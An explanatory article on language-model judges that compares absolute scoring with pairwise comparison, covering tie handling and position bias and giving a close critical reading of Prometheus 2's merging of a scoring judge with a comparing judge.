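# Absolute scoring versus pairwise comparison in evaluator models that write feedback

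## How a judge scores one answer or chooses between two

A judge, or evaluator model, is a language model that evaluates other models' answers. Developers use judges where no simple check exists. A program can check whether a sum matches the answer key, but not whether a summary is clear or an explanation suits a beginner. People can assess these qualities, but they are slow and expensive. Since 2023, researchers have given much of this work to language models. Many judges first write short feedback explaining their reasons, then give a verdict.

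In absolute scoring, also called direct assessment or pointwise evaluation, the judge sees one answer and scores it on a scale such as 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, also called pairwise ranking, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better.

Any strong chat model can act as a judge if a prompt asks it to. Researchers still train specialized judges with public weights, and *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Outsiders cannot inspect a proprietary model such as GPT-4, its owner can change it between experiments, and every call costs money. At the time, using GPT-4 to grade four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000.

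Accuracy would be a weak reason to choose a specially trained judge. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs on hard questions where only one answer is correct. OpenAI's o1, a general reasoning model that they only prompted to judge, picked the correct answer in both presentation orders on 83.7% of the pairs. The best specially trained judge in the comparison, which was their own, did so on 56.9%, though it has only 7 billion parameters and anyone can run it.

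### The two formats as functions

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, a judge that merges a scoring model with a comparing one, define each format by what goes in and what comes out:

Scoring: (instruction, answer, reference answer, rubric) → (feedback, score from 1 to 5)

Comparison: (instruction, answer A, answer B, reference answer, criterion) → (feedback, A or B)

The reference answer is an example that would earn the top score. With it, the judge doesn't have to solve the task before grading an answer. The rubric names a criterion and describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. A judge comparing two answers receives the criterion without the score descriptions, because it doesn't assign scores. Its feedback covers what the two answers share and where they differ.

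In this invented example, the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge than on the counter?" and the criterion is whether a reader who knows no chemistry can follow the explanation. Answer A reads: "Stale bread is mostly hardened starch, not dried-out bread. The starch slowly forms stiff crystals, and it does so fastest just above freezing." Answer B reads: "Starch in bread recrystallises after baking, a process called retrogradation. Fridge temperatures speed it up, so the crumb turns hard sooner." A judge might produce the following.

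| Format | Written feedback | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring, answer A | The cause is right and the words are plain. The answer also corrects the common belief that stale bread is simply dry. It does not explain why the crystals form. | 4 |
| Scoring, answer B | The cause is right and the effect on the crumb is clear. "Retrogradation" may put off some readers, though the sentence around it explains the term. | 4 |
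| Comparison | Both answers name starch as the cause and mention the effect of cold. A uses plainer words and clears up a common mistake. B leans on a technical term. | A |

A judge can give two answers the same score and still choose one when comparing them. The two results are consistent because both answers can deserve a 4 even if one is a little better.

Designing a judge involves deciding how many answers it sees and whether it outputs scores or a choice. Papers tend to treat these two decisions as one when they call a judge "pointwise" or "pairwise". Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate them in *J1* by training four kinds of judge.

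| The judge sees | The judge outputs | Can the order matter? | Can the answers tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | A score | No | Yes, with equal scores |
| Two answers | A score for each | Yes | Yes, with equal scores |
| Two answers | A choice | Yes | Only if the prompt offers a tie |
| Two answers | Scores, then a choice | Yes | Only if the prompt offers a tie |

A judge that scores two answers side by side outputs scores, as a judge that sees one answer does, but its scores are not absolute because the score for A may depend on B. If an experiment compares the first row with the third and finds a difference, either decision could be the cause.

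### The first open judges

The early open judges of 2023 each made these decisions differently. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a judge built to pick the best of several training set-ups for a chat model. This judge only compares answers. It sees two and outputs "1", "2" or "Tie", then a brief reason, then a reference answer of its own. Because a language model writes from left to right, text that follows the verdict cannot influence it, so PandaLM's reasons are justifications after the fact.

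Its training verdicts came from GPT-3.5, which often changed its choice when the order of the two answers was reversed. Wang and colleagues discarded every pair where this happened and kept 300,000 examples.

Prometheus only scores single answers. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 expand 50 handwritten rubrics into 1,000, then write 20,000 instructions to fit them and 100,000 answers with feedback, with an equal number of answers for each score. They trained Llama-2-Chat models on this data to write feedback before giving a score. On 45 rubrics, the 13-billion-parameter version's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. This sample was small and left out coding and mathematics.

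Auto-J can score a single answer or compare two, depending on the prompt. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained this 13-billion-parameter model on 3,436 comparisons and 960 single-answer evaluations, with GPT-4 again as the teacher. They showed it every pair in both orders during training and duplicated the single-answer examples to keep the two formats in balance.

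The evidence is mixed on whether writing feedback improves the verdict. When Kim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus to give scores without feedback, its correlation with GPT-4's scores fell from 0.847 to 0.673 on test data of the same kind as the training data. On Vicuna Bench, an outside set of 80 prompts, it fell only from 0.457 to 0.413. Li and colleagues found no loss in pairwise comparison. A version of Auto-J trained to give only the verdict agreed with people on 55.0% of pairs, compared with 54.8% for Auto-J itself.

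The feedback is also not always true. In an example from Li and colleagues, Auto-J criticizes an answer about grilling salmon for lacking specific cooking times, then quotes the times the answer gives, "5-7 minutes" and "3-4 minutes". Auto-J rated the answer 5. In their example of a comparison, Auto-J credits one email for including arrival and departure dates, although the other email also includes them.

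### From scores to preferences, and back

Subtracting one answer's score from another's gives a preference between them. If answers A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), A wins when s(A) − s(B) is positive, B wins when it is negative, and they tie when it is zero. The size of the difference also shows how clear the win is, which a choice between A and B alone does not.

Going the other way takes many comparisons. The simplest scale is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that an answer or a model wins. It depends on the opponents, because 70% against weak models is worth less than 70% against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each competitor a strength. If A has strength x and B has strength y, then

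P(A beats B) = exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(y)) = 1 / (1 + exp(y − x)).

The fitted strengths are those that make the predicted probabilities match the observed results as closely as possible. Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so their strengths differ by ln 3, about 1.1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A's strength is about 2.2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. The predictions depend only on differences in strength, so adding the same number to every strength doesn't change them.

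The prediction holds only if a single scale underlies the choices. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such scale. The fit will still return three strengths, but the cycle won't be visible in them.

The judge's errors also distort win rates. Suppose model A gives the better answer 70% of the time, and the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, whichever model wrote it. A's measured win rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the judge's error rate varies between pairs of models, the ranking can change too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) documents such changes on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It corrects the win rates with a small set of human labels.

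### Correlation and accuracy

Researchers usually test a scoring judge by correlating its scores with those that people or a stronger model gave the same answers. They compute Pearson's coefficient, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks, and Kendall's is based on how many pairs of answers both sets of scores put in the same order.

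A judge that scores every answer exactly one point too low still has a correlation of 1 with the correct scores. A judge can also achieve a high correlation by telling good answers from terrible ones across many prompts. A high correlation therefore does not guarantee that the judge can separate two decent answers to the same prompt, as pairwise comparison requires.

The usual measure for comparing judges is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer labeled "better". Accuracy can also be computed for a scoring judge by subtracting one answer's score from the other's, so papers use it to compare the two formats. How papers handle ties then matters a great deal.

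### Ties

Integer scores produce many ties. If a judge gave a 4 to 60% of answers, a 3 to 20% and a 5 to 20%, and the scores of two answers were independent, they would be equal in 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 44% of pairs. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, which would raise the share.

Let t be the share of pairs on which the judge gives a tie, and a its accuracy on the rest. Assume that every pair really does have a better answer. A strict count treats a tie as a failure:

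strict accuracy = (1 − t)a.

A lenient count gives half a point for a tie, which is what a coin toss would earn on average:

accuracy with half credit = (1 − t)a + t/2.

If a scoring judge gives both answers the same score in a fraction t = 0.4 of pairs and picks the better answer in a fraction a = 0.75 of the rest, its strict accuracy, which counts ties as wrong, is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Half credit for ties always adds t/2, which here gives 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. If a paper drops the tied pairs, the same judge gets 0.75. A comparing judge that never ties and is right 60% of the time beats the scoring judge by 15 points on the strict count but loses by 5 with half credit.

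In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge answers to MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, both by scoring each answer and by comparing pairs. They then converted the scores into preferences. On the first turn, with ties included, the comparisons agreed with human experts 66% of the time and the scores 60%. With ties excluded, both formats agreed with the experts 85% of the time, so much of the apparent advantage of comparison came from counting ties. But excluding ties removed 42% of the votes in the scoring format and 36% in the comparison format, and the remaining votes are presumably the easier ones.

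Other papers break ties instead of counting them. To test Prometheus on pairs, Kim and colleagues sampled new scores for both answers until one of them won. When Li and colleagues used Auto-J to select the best of many answers, they broke ties by taking the answer to which the model had given the higher output probability. Half credit for a tie is fair if the user needs one of two answers and can toss a coin, but the strict count fits better if the user needs to know which answer is better, because they learn nothing from a tie.

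Sometimes a tie is the correct verdict. Human labelers marked 373 of the 1,392 pairs in Li and colleagues' comparison test set as ties. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. The models gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, but when comparing the answers directly they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties. A judge that always picks a winner therefore has an advantage on benchmarks without ties, but is wrong when the answers are equally good.

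Scores need not be whole numbers. A language model assigns a probability to every score it could print next, and the expected score is the average of the possible scores weighted by those probabilities:

expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5).

In the bread example, suppose the judge gives answer A probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the scores 3, 4 and 5, and answer B 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. It prints 4, the most likely score, for both, but the expected scores are 4.2 and 3.8, so A wins. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) credits the idea of using expected scores to Liu and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023 for the evaluation method G-Eval. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) still computes its scores this way.

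Written feedback complicates the calculation because the probabilities depend on the feedback the judge has just written, and a different draft could change them. *G-VEval* (2024), which covers a judge of image and video captions, explains that the full calculation would average over all the feedback the judge might have written. Its experiments found so little variation between drafts that one was enough. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* uses more computation, sampling about 100 outputs and averaging their scores. Expected scores are also almost never exactly equal. Two equally good answers may score 4.02 and 4.01, and unless the user sets a minimum margin, the first will be preferred because of noise.

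### Position bias

A judge that compares two answers has to read one before the other, and it may favour an answer because of its place, which is called position bias. The bias shows up as a verdict flip, when the judge's choice changes after the answers swap places. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-bench question twice, so that the two answers were very similar. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs and favoured the first answer on 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent on 23.8% and favoured the first on 75%.

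Near-identical answers are a harsh test, and those models are long out of date, but later judges have the same problem. Xu and colleagues compared 11 judges on four benchmarks and found that consistency falls as the task gets harder, with the worst results on reasoning. They interpret the changed verdicts as a sign of guessing. Cleaning the training data does not remove the bias. PandaLM was trained only on pairs that its teacher had judged consistently, but when Li and colleagues tested it on their own pairs, it gave the same verdict in both orders 66.8% of the time. Auto-J, which was trained on every pair in both orders, reached 83.4%.

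The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Many later papers report position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders. For a scoring judge, it is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the strictly higher score. A pairwise judge that picks at random each time would score 25% on this measure, and one that always picks the first answer would score zero. Either would score 50% if each pair were judged once, in a random order.

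When a judge must choose and its verdict flips after the answers are swapped, exactly one of its two verdicts is right. Its accuracy averaged over both orders is therefore its position-consistent accuracy (the share of pairs it gets right in both orders) plus half the flip rate, the same formula as half credit for ties. On JudgeBench, Xu and colleagues report that CompassJudger-7B, an open judge, was consistent on 68.9% of pairs and right in both orders on 49.1%. It therefore flipped on 31.1% and was wrong both times on 19.7%, and its accuracy averaged over the two orders was about 65%. A study that gives scoring no credit for ties but tests pairwise comparison in only one order would favour pairwise comparison.

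### The usual case for each format

The argument for comparison is that it needs no fixed scale. A scoring judge has to use the same standard for a 4 on every prompt, while a comparing judge only has to decide which of two answers is better. Zheng and colleagues add that scoring may miss subtle differences, and that scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model is replaced. Both claims are plausible, but they don't test either directly. In their own results, scoring and comparison agreed with people equally often once ties were excluded, and they concluded that GPT-4 has a fairly stable internal standard.

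People who favor absolute scoring point out that it takes fewer model calls. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, or 240 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The gap shrinks if the user does not need every pair. A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, or 30 calls with both orders, though one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

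The other argument for scoring is that it has no order effect, because the judge sees only one answer at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues call scoring judges "inherently *consistent*", which is true in this narrow sense, but a judge can still give the same answer a different score on a second reading. When Kim and colleagues sampled GPT-4's scores repeatedly for the Prometheus experiments, two batches had a correlation of 0.952 on MT-bench, but only 0.835 on FLASK, a benchmark that grades separate skills such as logical thinking.

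## Prometheus 2: a scoring judge and a comparing judge merged into one

Auto-J learned to score and to compare in a single training run, whereas Prometheus 2 (May 2024) combines the two formats after training. Kim and colleagues trained one judge to score and another to compare, starting both from the same chat model, and then merged their parameters into one model. They did this with two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They report that the merged judge beats both a judge trained on the two formats together and the two specialists themselves. Their evidence is fairly strong for scoring but weaker for comparison.

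### Two datasets from the same answers

The scoring data was the Feedback Collection, the set of 100,000 scored answers used to train the first Prometheus. It holds five answers to each of 20,000 instructions, one for each score, so Kim and colleagues could build comparison data without collecting new answers. They paired the five answers to each instruction in all ten possible ways, which gave 200,000 pairs, and counted the higher-scored answer in each pair as the better one. They named the result the Preference Collection.

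The pairs still needed written feedback, so GPT-4 wrote it from a prompt containing both answers, the reference answer, the criterion and the name of the winner. The instructions were to explain why the winner was better, name it only at the end and never mention the reference answer. The feedback therefore reads like reasoning that leads to a verdict, even though the prompt already included the verdict.

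Five people with a background in language processing checked 200 of the items. They found that the feedback agreed with the verdict in 99.5% of cases and suited the criterion in 98.5%. In 88% of cases, they preferred it to the separate feedback GPT-4 had written earlier for each answer, pasted together. None of these checks tested whether the label itself was right.

The comparison data adds written comparisons and practice in comparing two answers, but no new judgments of quality, since its labels come from the scores. It has no ties, because the five answers to an instruction all have different scores. The scores differ by one point in four of the ten pairs and by two or more in the other six. GPT-4 wrote the answers to deserve those scores, so many pairs are probably easier to judge than answers from two good models.

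### Merging the parameters

Training a chat model to judge shifts its billions of parameters, mostly by small amounts. The two judges started from the same model, so every parameter in one has a counterpart in the other. The simplest merge takes a weighted average of each pair:

merged = α × scoring judge + (1 − α) × comparing judge.

Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the original chat model, 0.70 in the scoring judge and 0.40 in the comparing judge. With α = 0.5, the merged value is 0.55. Merging needs no further training, and the merged judge is no larger or slower than either of the two judges it combines.

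Task arithmetic, another merging method, multiplies each change that training made, here +0.20 and −0.10, by a coefficient and adds the results to the original value. With both coefficients at 0.5, the result is 0.55 again, and with both at 1, it is 0.60. The method therefore differs from a plain average only when the coefficients don't add up to 1. Kim and colleagues print a formula whose coefficients do add up to 1, yet they report different results for the two methods, so they presumably ran task arithmetic with other coefficients. Their task-arithmetic judge often produced unusable verdicts, such as a number when the prompt asked for A or B.

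DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets a random share p of the changes to zero, then divides the surviving changes by 1 − p. Each change survives with probability 1 − p, so the division preserves its size on average. The following invented example has four parameters and p = 0.5, so the surviving changes double.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from scoring training | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
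| After dropping and doubling | +0.40 | 0 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Change from comparison training | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| After dropping and doubling | 0 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.16 |
| DARE merge (average of the second and fourth rows) | +0.20 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Plain average of the original changes | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.05 | +0.07 |

Training moved parameter 1 in opposite directions in the two judges, so a plain average cancels most of both changes. DARE randomly dropped the comparing judge's change, which left nothing to cancel the scoring judge's. A different draw could have kept only the comparing judge's change, both changes, or neither. The method relies on most individual changes being redundant, so that a model can lose many of them and still keep the skill.

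Kim and colleagues tried six merging methods on the 7B model. Besides the three above, they tested SLERP, which moves between the models along an arc instead of a straight line, and TIES, which discards redundant changes and resolves sign conflicts. DARE can be followed by a plain average (DARE-linear) or by TIES's rule for sign conflicts (DARE-TIES). The averages below cover four scoring benchmarks and four comparison benchmarks.

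| Merging method | Average score correlation | Average pairwise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.652 | 78.06 |
| SLERP | 0.649 | 77.44 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.582 | 78.93 |
| TIES | 0.614 | 78.56 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.655 | 78.55 |
| DARE-linear | 0.660 | 78.44 |

The choice of merging method made little difference to pairwise comparison, where the six results were within 1.5 points of each other. For scoring, task arithmetic and TIES did worse than the other four, which were almost level. Kim and colleagues chose DARE-linear and also used it for the larger model, where they didn't test the alternatives because of the computation required.

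The Prometheus 2 paper gives conflicting merging methods for the 7B model. The list of training settings gives a linear merge with α = 0.5, while the discussion of merging methods gives DARE-linear. The published results of the finished 7B judge match those of the DARE-linear merge to the last digit on all eight benchmarks, so the judge was almost certainly made with DARE-linear.

### Merging against joint training

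The central experiment compares judges made from the same chat model by prompting it without training, training it on the dataset for one format, training it on both datasets together, and merging. For scoring, Kim and colleagues measured the correlation with GPT-4-1106's scores on Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK. For comparison, they measured agreement with human choices on HHH Alignment (221 pairs that test whether a judge prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers), pairs from MT Bench, and Auto-J's test set. They left out pairs that people had called ties.

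| Base model and method | Average score correlation | Average pairwise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompting only | 0.417 | 64.06 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on scoring | 0.539 | 64.82 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on comparison | – | 72.61 |
| Mistral-7B, joint training | 0.485 | 73.06 |
| Mistral-7B, merging | 0.624 | 73.50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, prompting only | 0.541 | 74.56 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, trained on scoring | 0.625 | 64.40 |
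| Mixtral-8x7B, trained on comparison | – | 75.36 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, joint training | 0.595 | 75.29 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, merging | 0.670 | 79.15 |

The merged 7B judge's average of 0.624 is probably slightly too high. It includes a correlation of 0.659 on FLASK, but the paper's main results give the same judge 0.617 on that test. The larger merged judge also has 0.659, which suggests a copying error. With 0.617, the average falls to about 0.610. Kim and colleagues posted a revised version in December 2024, a month after EMNLP published the paper, and it still contains both FLASK figures.

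The paper also contains smaller errors. It gives two different FLASK results for the untrained Mistral model, 0.480 and 0.448, and the three comparison results for untrained Mixtral average 74.12, not the reported 74.56. None of these corrections changes the ranking of the methods.

Joint training made the models worse at scoring than training on scores alone. The average correlation fell from 0.539 to 0.485 for the smaller model and from 0.625 to 0.595 for the larger one. The larger model's entire loss came from MT Bench, where its correlation dropped from 0.664 to 0.560. On Vicuna Bench and FLASK, its jointly trained version did slightly better than the version trained only on scores.

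Joint training hardly changed accuracy at pairwise comparison, raising the smaller model's by 0.45 points over the comparison specialist and lowering the larger model's by 0.07. A difference of 0.07 points is no evidence that the formats interfere with each other, though Kim and colleagues cite it as a sign that they do.

The merged judges did better at scoring than the jointly trained ones, by 0.139 for the smaller model (0.125 with the lower FLASK figure) and 0.075 for the larger. They also beat the scoring specialists on average, though the two were about equal on MT Bench at both sizes. In pairwise comparison, the larger merged judge beat the jointly trained one on all three benchmarks, by an average of 3.9 points.

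The smaller merged judge's 0.44-point lead over the jointly trained judge doesn't mean much, because the results vary so much between benchmarks. The merged judge scored 5.3 points higher on MT Bench but 5.4 points (12 pairs) lower on HHH Alignment.

Kim and colleagues picked the best of six merging methods on the same benchmarks they then reported, but this selection explains little of merging's lead over joint training in scoring. A plain linear merge of the 7B judges reached 0.642 on Vicuna Bench and 0.543 on MT Bench, while the jointly trained judge reached 0.548 and 0.450. On the three comparison benchmarks, the linear merge averaged 73.26%, about the same as joint training.

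The mix of training data is a more serious concern. The Preference Collection is twice the size of the Feedback Collection, so the jointly trained judge learned from two comparisons for every scored answer. Auto-J's developers took care to balance the formats. Kim and colleagues varied how much each judge contributed to the merge, but they report only one data mix for joint training. A different mix might have recovered some of the lost scoring ability. They also used a single random seed for training, apart from one control experiment, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

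The table also shows that specializing can make a model worse at the other task. After training on scores alone, Mixtral picked the better answer 64.40% of the time, about ten percentage points less than with no training.

### Why merging might work

Averaging several trained models often improves results even when they all learned the same task, because some of their errors cancel. To test whether this explained the gain, Kim and colleagues trained extra 7B judges with different random seeds and merged pairs trained on the same format. Two merged scoring judges had an average correlation of 0.517, below the 0.539 of a single one. Two merged comparing judges reached 72.21%, against 72.61% for one. Only merging a scoring judge with a comparing judge improved scoring, raising the average correlation to 0.624, or about 0.610 with the lower FLASK figure.

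For scoring, this is good evidence that combining just any two judges is not enough. For comparison, the results run only from 72.21% to 73.50%, too narrow a range to support much of a conclusion. The control also doesn't test averaging judges trained on different data. Judges trained on identical examples tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging them removes few errors, but judges trained on different data may share fewer mistakes. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, later attributed merging's advantage mainly to errors that the two judges do not share. They call the two datasets disjoint, although both contain the same instructions and answers.

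Kim and colleagues also varied α, the scoring judge's share in a linear merge. The merged model scored best at α = 0.5 and compared best at α = 0.3. They conclude that learning to compare helps scoring more than learning to score helps comparison.

The size of the gains supports this for the smaller model. Kim and colleagues multiply correlations by 100 to put them on the same scale as accuracy. On that scale, merging added 8.5 points to the scoring specialist's result (7.1 with the lower FLASK figure) and 0.9 to the comparing specialist's. For the larger model the gains were nearly equal, at 4.5 and 3.8. Correlation and accuracy are also different units, so the gains aren't strictly comparable.

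Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that merging works because scoring and comparing are similar enough for one set of parameters to do both without getting worse, but different enough that merging does better than joint training. They add that a fundamental explanation is still missing. Their suggestion fits the results, but without a measure of similarity, researchers cannot use it to predict which other pairs of tasks would merge well.

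### Scores and comparisons on the same pairs

The headline results don't show which format is more reliable, because they use different measures and come from tests run under different conditions. The larger Prometheus 2 judge's scores correlate with human scores at 0.555 on FLASK, and its choices agree with people's 79.98% of the time on Auto-J's test set. In the scoring tests the judge saw a reference answer, and GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus supplied most of the scores it had to match. In most of the comparison tests it saw no reference answer, and people supplied the labels.

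When Kim and colleagues removed the reference answers on FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2 judge's correlation with human scores fell from 0.555 to 0.411, and the smaller one's fell from 0.545 to 0.425. GPT-4-1106's correlation fell less, from 0.679 to 0.616. The untrained Mixtral model's fell only from 0.386 to 0.377, so without a reference answer the larger judge was only slightly better than the model it was trained from. Prometheus 2 seems to have learned to check answers against the reference as much as to judge them on their own merits.

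Because GPT-4 wrote the training data, a judge's high correlation with GPT-4's scores partly reflects imitation. On FLASK, the larger judge's correlation was 0.659 with GPT-4-1106 and about 0.10 lower with human scores.

A fairer test uses the same pairs for both formats. Kim and colleagues had five judges compare the two answers in each pair and, separately, score each answer on its own. A judge's scores counted as correct if the answer people preferred got the higher score. The table gives the percentage correct.

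| Judge | HHH Alignment: scores | HHH Alignment: comparison | MT Bench: scores | MT Bench: comparison | Auto-J test set: scores | Auto-J test set: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J (13B) | 46.61 | 75.57 | 48.14 | 69.12 | 47.40 | 76.64 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 74.21 | 74.66 | 63.24 | 70.78 | 68.11 | 75.07 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 81.45 | 85.52 | 61.67 | 71.96 | 66.54 | 79.98 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 83.71 | 90.95 | 68.04 | 79.90 | 54.27 | 83.12 |
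| Claude 3 Opus | 84.62 | 94.57 | 62.65 | 77.65 | 61.04 | 82.90 |

Pairwise comparison beats absolute scoring in all 15 cases, but Kim and colleagues counted tied scores as errors. That would explain how Auto-J's scores could be right less than half the time.

Kim and colleagues don't report how often the scores tied, but their figures limit how much of the gap between scoring and comparison ties can explain. Giving ties half credit would recover at most half of a judge's errors, and only if every error was a tie. In that case, GPT-4-1106's accuracy by scoring would rise from 83.71% to 91.9% on HHH Alignment, just above its accuracy by comparison. On Auto-J's test set, it would rise from 54.27% to 77.1%, still six points below its accuracy by comparison.

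By the same calculation, comparison stays ahead of scoring in five of the 15 cases regardless of the number of ties: Auto-J and Claude 3 Opus on both HHH Alignment and Auto-J's test set, and GPT-4-1106 on Auto-J's test set. In the other ten, which method is ahead depends on the number of ties. For Prometheus-2-7B on HHH Alignment, ties on 1% of the pairs would be enough to put scoring ahead.

Kim and colleagues also ran each comparison only once, so these figures leave out position bias.

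Kim and colleagues treat a small gap between the formats as a sign of a robust judge, and Prometheus 2 has smaller gaps than the other three. But a judge can also have a small gap because it compares badly. On all three benchmarks, the 7B judge has a smaller gap than the 8x7B judge and is worse at comparing. The 7B judge's reported gap of 0.45 points on HHH Alignment may also be an error, since its results on the benchmark's four categories average about 76.5%, not the 74.66% the paper reports.

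Kim and colleagues also combined the two formats. Where human labels included ties, they had each judge score both answers first, then compare them only if the scores differed. Equal scores counted as a tie. The larger Prometheus 2 judge agreed with people on 55.07% of the MT Bench pairs and 58.41% of the Auto-J pairs, while GPT-4-1106 reached 60.38% and 52.80%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat model that was not trained as a judge did as well as Prometheus 2 on MT Bench, with 55.14%, so Prometheus 2's training doesn't seem to have helped it much to recognize when two answers are equally good.

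### Repeated scores and preference cycles

To see how stable the scores are, Kim and colleagues had each judge score the same answers three times with random sampling. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the three scores always match and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. For pairwise comparison, they measured transitivity, which means that a judge that prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A.

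| Judge | Agreement on Vicuna Bench | Agreement on MT Bench | Agreement on FLASK | Transitivity of comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.516 | 0.439 | 0.588 | 87.10 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.602 | 0.534 | 0.599 | 97.60 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, untrained | 0.546 | 0.623 | 0.698 | 90.45 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.638 | 0.686 | 0.787 | 96.75 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.836 | 95.70 |
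| Claude 3 Opus | 0.828 | 0.860 | 0.898 | 96.20 |

Training made the scores somewhat more consistent across repeated runs, but on MT Bench and FLASK the untrained Mixtral's scores were more consistent than the trained 7B judge's. Merging itself doesn't seem to add consistency. The 7B version of the first Prometheus, which only scores, was almost as consistent as the merged 7B judge (0.605, 0.536 and 0.597), though it started from a different chat model.

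The high transitivity figures are less impressive than they look. Kim and colleagues trained the judge on 200,000 comparison labels and measured its transitivity on the same kind of data, where every label comes from a single scale of 1 to 5 and cycles cannot occur. A transitive judge can also be wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

The agreement columns measure whether a judge gives the same result when run again, while the transitivity column measures whether its verdicts on different pairs are consistent with each other. A judge could have almost no cycles and still change many close verdicts on a second run, so the figures also don't show that comparison is more stable than scoring.

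### Later results and uses of the recipe

Prometheus 2 was the strongest open judge in most of its own tests in 2024, but general chat models soon caught up. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested it on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs of answers covering chat, safety and reasoning. The 7B judge picked the better answer 72.1% of the time and the 8x7B judge 74.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer chat model with no special training as a judge, reached 78.2%.

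Prometheus-2-7B, the older judge, still did better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at selecting answers by score, although it was worse at choosing between two answers. Pombal and colleagues tested this with best-of-n selection, in which a small model wrote 30 answers to each prompt and a judge scored them all and kept the best. They ran the test in French, Chinese and Hindi, and had another model compare the selected answers with a fixed set of reference answers. From the resulting ratings, they calculated how often the selected answers would beat the small model's ordinary output. The result was 62.6% with Prometheus-2-7B as the judge and 55.9% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

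M-Prometheus is a family of multilingual judges with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It reuses Prometheus 2's two datasets and prompt format, and adds new data in five languages, plus translations to evaluate. It is less clear whether it reuses the merge. Pombal and colleagues say they used joint training "for simplicity" in the experiments behind their design choices, and they list only a single run over the data in the training settings for the final models.

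In one of those experiments, Pombal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model Prometheus-2-7B was built from, jointly on the two original datasets. The jointly trained judge did worse than the merged Prometheus-2-7B on all five of the paper's tests.

| Test | Joint training | Prometheus-2-7B (merged) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, accuracy (%) | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| RewardBench translated into 23 languages, accuracy (%) | 64.5 | 67.3 |
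| MM-Eval, a benchmark in 18 languages, accuracy (%) | 54.3 | 60.9 |
| Literary translation, rank correlation with people | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Best-of-30 selection, win rate (%) | 61.8 | 62.6 |

The first three rows measure pairwise comparison, where Kim and colleagues found almost no difference at this size. But Pombal and colleagues did not design this to test merging, and the two judges may differ in other training settings.

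Two other groups merged a scoring judge with a comparing one. Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Feedback Collection and another on the Preference Collection, then merged them. The merged judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.49 on BiGGen Bench, a broad set of tasks with its own scoring criteria, up from 0.39 for the untrained model. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 66% to 68%.

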